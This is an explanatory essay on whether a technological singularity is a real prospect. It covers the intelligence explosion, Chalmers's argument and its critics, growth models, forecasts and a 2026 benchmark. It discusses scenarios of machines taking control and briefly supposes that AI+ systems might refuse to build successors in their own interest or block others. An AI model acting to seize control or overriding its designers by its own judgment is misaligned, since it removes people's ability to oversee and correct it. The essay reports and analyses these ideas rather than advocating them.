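# Is a technological singularity a real prospect, and can people shape it in advance?

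## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence fairly quickly rises far beyond human ability because machines have taken over designing better machines. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed the idea for decades while most academics ignored it. People who take it seriously think its consequences would be very large. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) says the possible results include cures for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and the end of the human race.

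The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, as at the centre of a black hole. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings in use. One of them, the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts slowing down, is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. Only one involves a rate of progress that literally becomes infinite, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think that plausible. Some readers have still dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because of the name.

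### Three meanings

Most serious uses of the word fall into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them this way in a 2007 post for the institute and described a modest and a strong version of each.

One meaning of the singularity, associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is accelerating change. In this view, each generation of tools helps people make the next, so progress speeds up. People also invest more in a technology as it gets cheaper and better, which raises the growth rate itself. When one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another such as the transistor replaces it. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year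 2000. The modest version of the claim is that people wrongly expect change to continue at about its recent pace. The strong version is that the curves of technological progress are smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treats the singularity as a horizon in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), describing it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The modest version of this claim is that a world containing minds better than ours will differ in kind from the present. The strong version is that nobody can predict anything about that world, because anyone who could work out what a superhuman mind would do would have to be equally clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who knew where it would move would have to play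 chess as well as it did.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Human intelligence has produced all our technology so far. If technology can produce better intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In the strong version of the idea, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of about the same size.

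From here on, "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, which Chalmers calls the core sense of the term. The looser uses are still common. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity and called it part of one long exponential, which is closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Good's.

Accelerating change does not imply an intelligence explosion. Computers could get cheaper at a steady exponential rate for a century while human engineers did all the designing. An explosion also doesn't require earlier acceleration. Sandberg formalizes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays fixed and machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt. People are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own, so they notice very little for years. Machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising at the same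 rate. Machines are now better designers than humans, so an intelligence explosion could start.

The strong versions of these claims conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that engineers far cleverer than any human would improve chips no faster than humans do. They are also predicting a period that, under Vinge's strong claim, cannot be predicted.

The horizon and the explosion can also occur without each other. A world war can invalidate every forecast without involving intelligent machines. And an explosion need not make everything unpredictable, since a spectator who can't guess a chess program's next move can still bet safely that it will win. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff expected the reverse of Vinge's horizon. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he thought very intelligent machines would predict the results of social action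 much better than people can, though he was less sure that anyone would use the predictions wisely.

### Levels, loops and takeoff

Chalmers lays out the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise, using three terms for its stages. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is far stricter than the everyday use of the term. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

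The labels make sense only if intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers admits is an assumption. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him leave aside whether a machine is conscious, and he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Vinge shows why one might want that last rule by imagining a dog's mind running very fast and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. He calls a mind like ours running faster "weakly" superhuman and reserves "strongly" superhuman for a mind that is better in kind.

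Recursive self-improvement drives the explosion. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: improving software, improving chip technology, and producing more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, and it will probably be the first that AI runs without human help.

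Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it leaves people no time to react, and "soft" or "slow" if it does. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, distinguishes hard from soft takeoff only by how quickly each reaches the physical limits. So a person can believe in an intelligence explosion and still expect it to be gradual.

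### Where the idea came from

Chalmers finds such scenarios in science fiction as early as John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution". Among scientists, Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and then take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes that passage and dates Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959.

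In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with his friend, one of the founders of computing, about how technology kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam gives this one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character, and does not mention intelligent machines there. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. If so, the first recorded use of the word "singularity" referred to accelerating change, and the idea of an intelligence explosion came from another source.

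The idea came from Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote the line often leave out this condition. Good also thought that building such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

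Twenty years later Solomonoff divided the path into milestones. The first was a general theory of problem solving. Later ones included a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, then machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and finally machines with many times that capacity. He noted that attempts at self-improvement had so far failed. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, could not improve its own methods, and a later program called Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself.

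Vinge linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine article. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. His 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, spread the idea much more widely. It also included routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI, such as computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge cared about superhuman intelligence however it arose, and Vinge (2005) repeated this view in a talk. Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year, used the word for his smooth curves of technological progress. For many readers, the word has since meant both the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the progress that Kurzweil described.

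### The speed explosion

In one version of the idea, computer speed becomes infinite on a particular date. Ordinary exponential growth does not lead to this. If human engineers need two years to design each computer twice as fast as the last, speed doubles every two years and becomes very large, but never infinite.

Now replace the engineers with programs of human ability that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. After that the designers think twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year, the two years after that into six months, and so on:

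2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed and the computers run 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. At four years the formula gives infinite speed. Yudkowsky made nearly this argument in 1996, and Chalmers calls it the speed explosion.

The speed explosion is logically independent of the intelligence explosion. The programs above get faster but no more intelligent, and we can equally imagine machines that become more intelligent while running at a constant speed. But the two can also combine. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last (supposing such a percentage is meaningful), both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years.

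Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff, whose own equations count researchers instead of clock speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with its starting size set at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In this model, money adds researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite time for any positive R. If a machine workforce equal to the whole community costs 100 million dollars and people spend 10 million a year (R = 0.1), that happens after about 11 years. It takes 4.6 years if they spend 100 million a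 year and 21.5 if they spend 1 million, so a hundredfold increase in spending shortens the wait by less than a factor of five.

Solomonoff did not believe that the infinity in his equations would occur. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. The doubtful assumption in his own equations was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

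Physics rules out the literal infinity, because a finite amount of energy in a finite space can store only so much information and no signal travels faster than light. But the brain is far below these limits. Sandberg gives the maximum storage of a one-kilogram object about a metre across as roughly 10⁴³ bits, while Kurzweil put the memory of a human brain at about 10¹³. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and pass signals along at around 150 metres a second, about two million times slower than light. Nobody knows how to build anything near the storage limit, so it can't be used to predict what engineers will achieve.

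Well before physics gets in the way, construction does. No factory turns out a new processor in two minutes, however fast its designers think. Suppose that each generation takes two years of thought plus six months of building that no amount of thought can shorten. The intervals are then 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and they never fall below six months. The infinity is gone and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Even so, after ten years the computers would be about 4,000 times as fast, where human designers under the same rule would have managed a factor of 16. (Both versions assume that each doubling is no harder than the last, which is a lot to assume.)

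### Early dates

People have been putting dates on all this since the 1960s. Chalmers collected the forecasts by Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil in this table.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, "more probable than not" |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines far beyond the whole computer science community | About 2022 to 2076, if one adds up his intervals |
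| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | Surprising before 2040, better than even by 2100 |

The forecasts are hard to compare because they are not all about the same event. Kurzweil, for example, put the singularity at 2045, well after his date for human-level AI. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed without the events they predicted. Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI run to 2030, so it is too early to call them wrong.

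A missed date is evidence mainly against the method that produced it. Yudkowsky based his predicted date of 2021 on the trend in computing speed and a guess at the brain's processing power, and he later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the bottleneck was software, and nobody had found the right algorithms. Yudkowsky came to a similar view in his later essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which treats the arrival date as the result of three factors. Only one of them, the supply of computing power, follows a trend that anyone can extend, and not knowing either of the others is enough to spoil the prediction. He thinks a person can have good reason to expect something without being able to tell when it will happen.

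That is fair, but it can become an excuse. A missed date should lower confidence in the idea itself, especially if the forecast was confident. If someone in 1965 gave a 50 per cent chance that ultraintelligent machines are possible, and a 60 per cent chance of seeing one by 2000 if they are, then the 50 per cent should fall to about 29 when 2000 passes without one. For someone who began with the same 50 per cent but thought the machines could take centuries, and so gave only a 10 per cent chance by 2000, it should fall to about 47.

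Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong about the singularity. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. People would have some very powerful machines that never "woke up". This period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Processor clock speeds did stall in that decade, but the amount of computing a dollar buys kept rising.

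## The argument that human-level machines lead to superintelligence

Good's argument leads to a series of machines, each of which designs one more intelligent than itself. But he doesn't say how large each improvement would be, and a series can increase forever without rising much above its starting point. For example, the series 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on never reaches 2.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. With AI for the human level, AI+ for anything above the most intelligent human and AI++ for superintelligence, the steps are:

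1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three hold, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers the whole span, so it allows an extra century or so. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but he chose longer periods to make the premises easier to defend. Their length matters to an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who found the conclusion too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is growing anyway, with IQ scores rising by about three points a decade. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that this comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might take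 people to the level of AI+, but it would fall far short of a gap like the one between a human and a mouse.

Defeaters are events or choices that stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a lack of interest and a ban. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument before the paper came out, complained that this clause reduces it to the claim that something is true unless something else shows it to be false. His objection would hold if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, but Chalmers's definition is narrower. If machines turn out to be unable to design much better machines, the argument is wrong, because a missing capacity is not a defeater. Chalmers admits that the distinction is less clear for resources. A shortage of energy could count as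 a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

Doubts about each step of the argument add up. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the three steps, given the ones before it, and who sees a 70 per cent chance that no defeater turns up, should be about 51 per cent sure that superintelligence will arrive by the route the argument describes.

### Can people build human-level AI?

The main argument for the first step is that people could create AI by emulating the brain, which means simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries.

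Some philosophers deny that any machine could match us. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and J. R. Lucas argued from this that human minds can do more than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose also thinks that no computation can reproduce human thought, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but his main answer is that his own argument doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, engineers could perhaps build devices that use the same processes. Dreyfus's objection leaves room for machines that work more like networks of neurons, and the leading models of 2026 are neural networks.

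John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that produced superintelligent results without understanding anything would change the world just as much. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a dualism this strong.

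Several commentators had more practical doubts, which Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, sorts by the premise they attack. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks replacing a brain neuron by neuron is conceivable but meaningless in practice. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that nobody can separate a brain from its surroundings, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubts that anyone can simulate its physics closely enough. Chalmers answers that people can simulate the surroundings too, though this would take more resources, and that his timescale allows centuries for the work. He guesses that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and one more for the body and its environment. These are rough estimates, as he says himself, but an opponent has to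 explain why three centuries would not be enough.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence (AI++). He noted that ordinary computers cannot by themselves create a machine that solves problems no computer can solve. Chalmers replies that superintelligence need not involve that kind of power. If human brains are no more powerful than computers in this sense, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within the same class, so intelligence can vary widely within it.

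Chalmers's other argument for the first step is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's commentary examines a weakness in this argument, which is a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion, anyone wondering about the odds would live on one of those planets, so our existence is little evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolution of human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth is not exceedingly improbable. In his reply, Chalmers nonetheless reduced evolution to a supporting role and rested his case on emulation.

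Instead of emulating brains, AI researchers have built the current models with machine learning, which Chalmers mentioned in 2010 as one more possibility. Emulation now matters mainly as a reason to think that human-level AI is possible.

### From human-level AI to AI+

For the second step, Chalmers relies on what he calls extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same problem, since copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run emulations on faster hardware, put many of them to work together, or experiment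 on them in ways nobody could try on a living person.

Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. Programmers improve nearly every program they write, and a better learning algorithm or a longer training run should give a better machine. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted this for all three methods and added that advances in hardware come in unpredictable jumps. He also argued that no method extends without limit. Chalmers accepts this but says it doesn't undermine his argument, because getting from AI to AI+ takes only a small extension.

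An opponent could still say that progress will stop at the human level, either because we are about as intelligent as anything can be or because people can't create anything better than themselves, but either would be an odd coincidence. Machines have already passed that level in one narrow field. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), the transcript of a public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Chalmers points to programs that taught themselves the board game Go from scratch and surpassed the best human players. Unlike most work, though, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

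People might also reach greater-than-human intelligence by improving their brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers expects this to be at most an early stage, because brain tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also limit how far it can be improved.

### From AI+ to superintelligence

The third step is the intelligence explosion itself. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. An AIₙ₊₁ is a system that an AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. The argument then works like mathematical induction. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁, and whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters. Enough steps of at least δ add up to superintelligence.

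Whether machine intelligence appears to explode depends on the scale used to measure it. If machines double their score every generation on one scale, they gain a constant 0.3 points every generation on the base-10 logarithm of that scale. Chalmers therefore wants a measure that fits our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach that multiple.

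Everything now depends on whether an AIₙ can always produce an AIₙ₊₁. For this Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how it could fail. A 10 per cent gain might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is

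1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so the machines level off at about 21 per cent above the intelligence they started from, however many generations follow. The table compares this with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
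| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

In the middle case, intelligence grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to reach double its starting level, which is too slow to call an explosion. Good's reasoning fits all three columns, because in each of them every machine designs a better one.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least a fixed size, δ. That is true, but it leaves open whether such steps will keep coming. Chalmers thinks they will because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is Turing, who was not enormously more intelligent than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers suspects that a 10 per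 cent gain in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs worth considerably more than 10 per cent.

The Turing example is weaker than it looks. It compares two designers facing the same problem, while the thesis is about a series of designers whose problems may get harder as the easy improvements run out. The computers Turing designed were also not more intelligent than he was. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the growth assumptions behind the singularity are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers does not overcome the case against them.

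A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the form of the argument by applying it to teaching. He or she defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers suggests two reasons: ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, because the pupils' brains set a limit. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can answer that machine designers can change the brain as well. That seems right, but it removes only one of the causes of diminishing returns.

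Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine, in which each machine can produce a better one of the same type, and only for about a hundred generations. The series could even start below the human level, if some fairly stupid system happened to be good at improving itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" are a theoretical example, but Chalmers noted that nobody had implemented them. The "soon after" in the third step requires the further assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

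As a fallback, Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, he thinks it would be to us as we are to a dog, if not a mouse. A team of the same size would have to work about 160 million times as fast to do this. The project also had to build reactors and factories, and faster thinking would not have finished those in a second. And by Chalmers's own rule, extra speed is not extra intelligence, so the fallback changes what the argument is supposed to prove.

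### Is intelligence one measurable thing?

The argument assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare it between systems. There is some basis for this in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this pattern by a general factor, g. Others deny that g is real, and Cosma Shalizi has argued that it is a statistical artefact. Even if g is real, the correlations come from human brains and need not hold in machines with a different design.

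Hanson doubts that individual minds are the right thing to measure. He would track what whole communities can do, and a community can become more capable without anyone in it getting smarter.

Pigliucci complained that Chalmers never said what AI, AI+ and AI++ mean, and that he left his critics to disprove claims he should have supported himself. The published paper does define the terms and argue for each premise. But Pigliucci's complaint about the definitions still partly holds, because they compare levels without supplying a unit. "As far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse" gives only a direction and a rough sense that the distance is large, which is hard to combine with talk of 10 per cent gains.

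Pigliucci is less convincing when he brings in consciousness. He argued that computing power can't be the problem, because we have machines far faster than any brain that are still nowhere near intelligent. Chalmers also thought that software was the bottleneck. But Pigliucci moves from intelligence to consciousness as if the same arguments applied to both, and he offered his own taste in art as something that may not be computable. A summary of his later work on uploading minds to computers, by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), lists four reasons he gives for doubting that an upload would be conscious. Even if all four are good reasons, they don't count against an intelligence explosion, because a machine can design better machines whether or not it is conscious.

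According to Chalmers, Dennett's only direct objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter a great deal. This is a good answer about importance, but it doesn't show that the things we care about are the ones that help a machine build its successor.

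Most of what Dennett wrote on the subject was about priorities. In *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett, 2012), he called thinking about the singularity an imprudent pastime because it distracts people from their dependence on the internet. Goebel (2025), in *Dualism (5)*, quotes the passage and agrees about the singularity, though he thinks the internet would be very hard to bring down. Chalmers replied to this criticism that a topic can be important even if another matters more. He thinks at least a hundred people should be working on the singularity if there is even a 1 per cent chance of one within a century.

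### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers's better reply to these doubts is to replace the word "intelligence" with two capacities. The first, G, has to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. The second, H, is something we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

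Chalmers defines G′(x) as the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if, among the systems that descend from us, raising G by some factor raises G′ by at least the same factor.

Suppose human programming ability (our G) is 100 and the best programmer we can build has an ability of 110 (our G′). That machine has 1.1 times our G, so under the condition it must have at least 1.1 times our G′, which means it can build a programmer with at least 121. That one can build a programmer with at least 133, and so on without end. If instead the machine with 110 could build nothing better than 115.5, its G′ would be only 1.05 times ours, and the condition would fail at the first step.

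The link to H can be much looser, since each level of H only has to be guaranteed by some level of G. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, it will take 73 generations with G growing 10 per cent per generation. But the condition also allows much slower growth. Suppose H goes up by one point each time G increases tenfold. H still passes every level eventually, but each point takes about 25 generations and is a smaller proportional gain than the last. Chalmers's conclusion that H will rise without limit would still be true, but the rise would be so slow that hardly anyone would notice it.

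G can also improve designers' ability to create other systems that have H, even if it doesn't improve H in the designers themselves. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. There is little reason to think that better programmers are happier, but they might be better at creating happy beings, if they chose to. Similarly, a machine with no talent for diplomacy could build one that had it.

This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so it deals with Shalizi's doubt about g and most of Dennett's. It still needs the proportionality thesis, which is now the condition that G′ keeps pace with G. An unspecified G leaves the argument incomplete, because someone still has to name a capacity, measure it, and show that it amplifies itself. Pigliucci's view that it makes the argument empty is too strong.

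### A hard case: the models of 2026

The abilities of current AI models are so uneven that it is hard to place the models on a single scale. The same generation of models that contributed to computer-checked progress on the mathematical Navier–Stokes problem can miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured failures of the latter kind in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 questions that people find easy and added three close variants of each, for a total of 544. One question is how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

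The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a question and all its variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent, and the worst of the 18 models scored 18.6 per cent. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors in seeing what was in a picture.

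People also took part, and on average they did worse than the best models. Working alone with pen and paper, they answered 90.8 per cent of the original 136 questions correctly, but they did not try the variants. If their mistakes were independent, they would have got a question and its three variants all right about 68 per cent of the time, with one attempt at each. So the results don't show that people are reliable and machines are not.

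They do show that people and machines find different things hard. On the larger pool of 315 questions from which the test was drawn, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76 per cent) and best on vision (84 per cent). On the final questions, the models did best on mathematical questions (98 per cent) and worst on vision (83 per cent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the test exaggerates how uneven the machines are, and only the order of the categories is comparable between the two groups. Still, whether such a model is above or below the average human depends on which questions one counts.

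The G and H version requires H to rise when G does, but H can start from a low level, so a lopsided profile is not in itself a problem. The evidence that the two rise together is mixed. Newer versions of two models improved at both mathematics and vision. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate of 16 correct answers in a row rose from 92.5 to 98.3 per cent on mathematical questions and from 73.9 to 90.2 per cent on vision. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 70.8 to 83.3 per cent on mathematics and from 30.5 to 62.4 per cent on vision. But when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning effort, its mathematical score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent and its vision score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

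None of these scores measures G, if G is the ability to design better AI. A model could be very good at designing AI and still miscount the mugs. Unreliability matters more for G than poor visual perception does, because research takes many steps and small error rates compound. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 50 steps with no checking comes out right only 36 per cent of the time. Machines can check their own work, and so can people.

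The results also give some support to the main worry in Dennett's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), which is that people will trust clueless machines with authority far beyond their competence. It is easy to trust a system too much when it is nearly always right but fails at things no person would think to check. This danger doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though.

### Three kinds of obstacle

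Chalmers sorts everything that could prevent a singularity into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle means that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. A correlation obstacle means that some capacity does amplify itself, but the abilities we care about don't increase with it. A manifestation obstacle means that the capacities exist, but something stops anyone from using them.

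Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously among the structural obstacles. Another possible obstacle is a ceiling on intelligence close to the human level. Physics must set a ceiling somewhere, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it. A third possibility is that higher levels exist but we have no way of getting to them. A designer who improves a machine only by small steps may get stuck at a design that no small step improves, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers answers that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there should be many paths to higher levels, and that an intelligent designer can spot a promising but very different design and jump to it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that building a machine better than ourselves would first take complete self-knowledge. That objection now looks weak, since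 engineers have trained very capable models without anything like a complete theory of the mind.

Chalmers has less to offer against correlation obstacles. Runaway growth in programming ability might bring little improvement in solving social problems, or in making war or peace. He calls the extent of the correlations an open question but suspects there will be enough of them to make an explosion interesting. His best support is that improvement could come indirectly, with better programmers building specialists for whatever abilities they lack themselves.

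Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or something else they need, and Chalmers admits that this one could too, though he expects available energy to last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters are motivational, since people may not want to build such machines or may prevent others from doing so.

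In the 2019 conversation, Dennett said he had almost no disagreement with Chalmers about what is possible. People could also build a bridge across the Atlantic, he said, but they never will, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He wanted "smart tools", not artificial colleagues. Chalmers replied that the incentives point the other way. Drivers used to follow the route on a screen, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow it on the motorway. He thinks armies and stock traders will have even stronger reasons to take the slow human out of the loop. Goebel argues, much like Dennett, that nobody would pay for a machine that ignores orders. But an obedient machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion if somebody ordered it to design a better one.

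In 2010 Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were what was most likely to prevent a singularity. In his 2012 reply, he wrote that its prospects may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it. Awret credits Aleksander with a version of the worry about this thesis, but much more of the symposium was about whether machines can think at all.

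AI+ systems might also be unwilling to create successors, either because they see that it is not in their interests or because their designers made them that way. A single AI+ that badly wants to create something better could be enough to overcome this if it is the first. If it comes later, Chalmers thinks the existing AI+ systems may be able to stop it.

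## The sceptical case from diminishing returns

Thorstad disputes the proportionality thesis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to take machines far beyond us. His five reasons for doubt don't make a singularity physically impossible, but he thinks they mean that believers need a strong argument. He thinks neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), has supplied one.

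### How fast and how far

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and control our future.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for a singularity. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20 years. Most believers therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity within a finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

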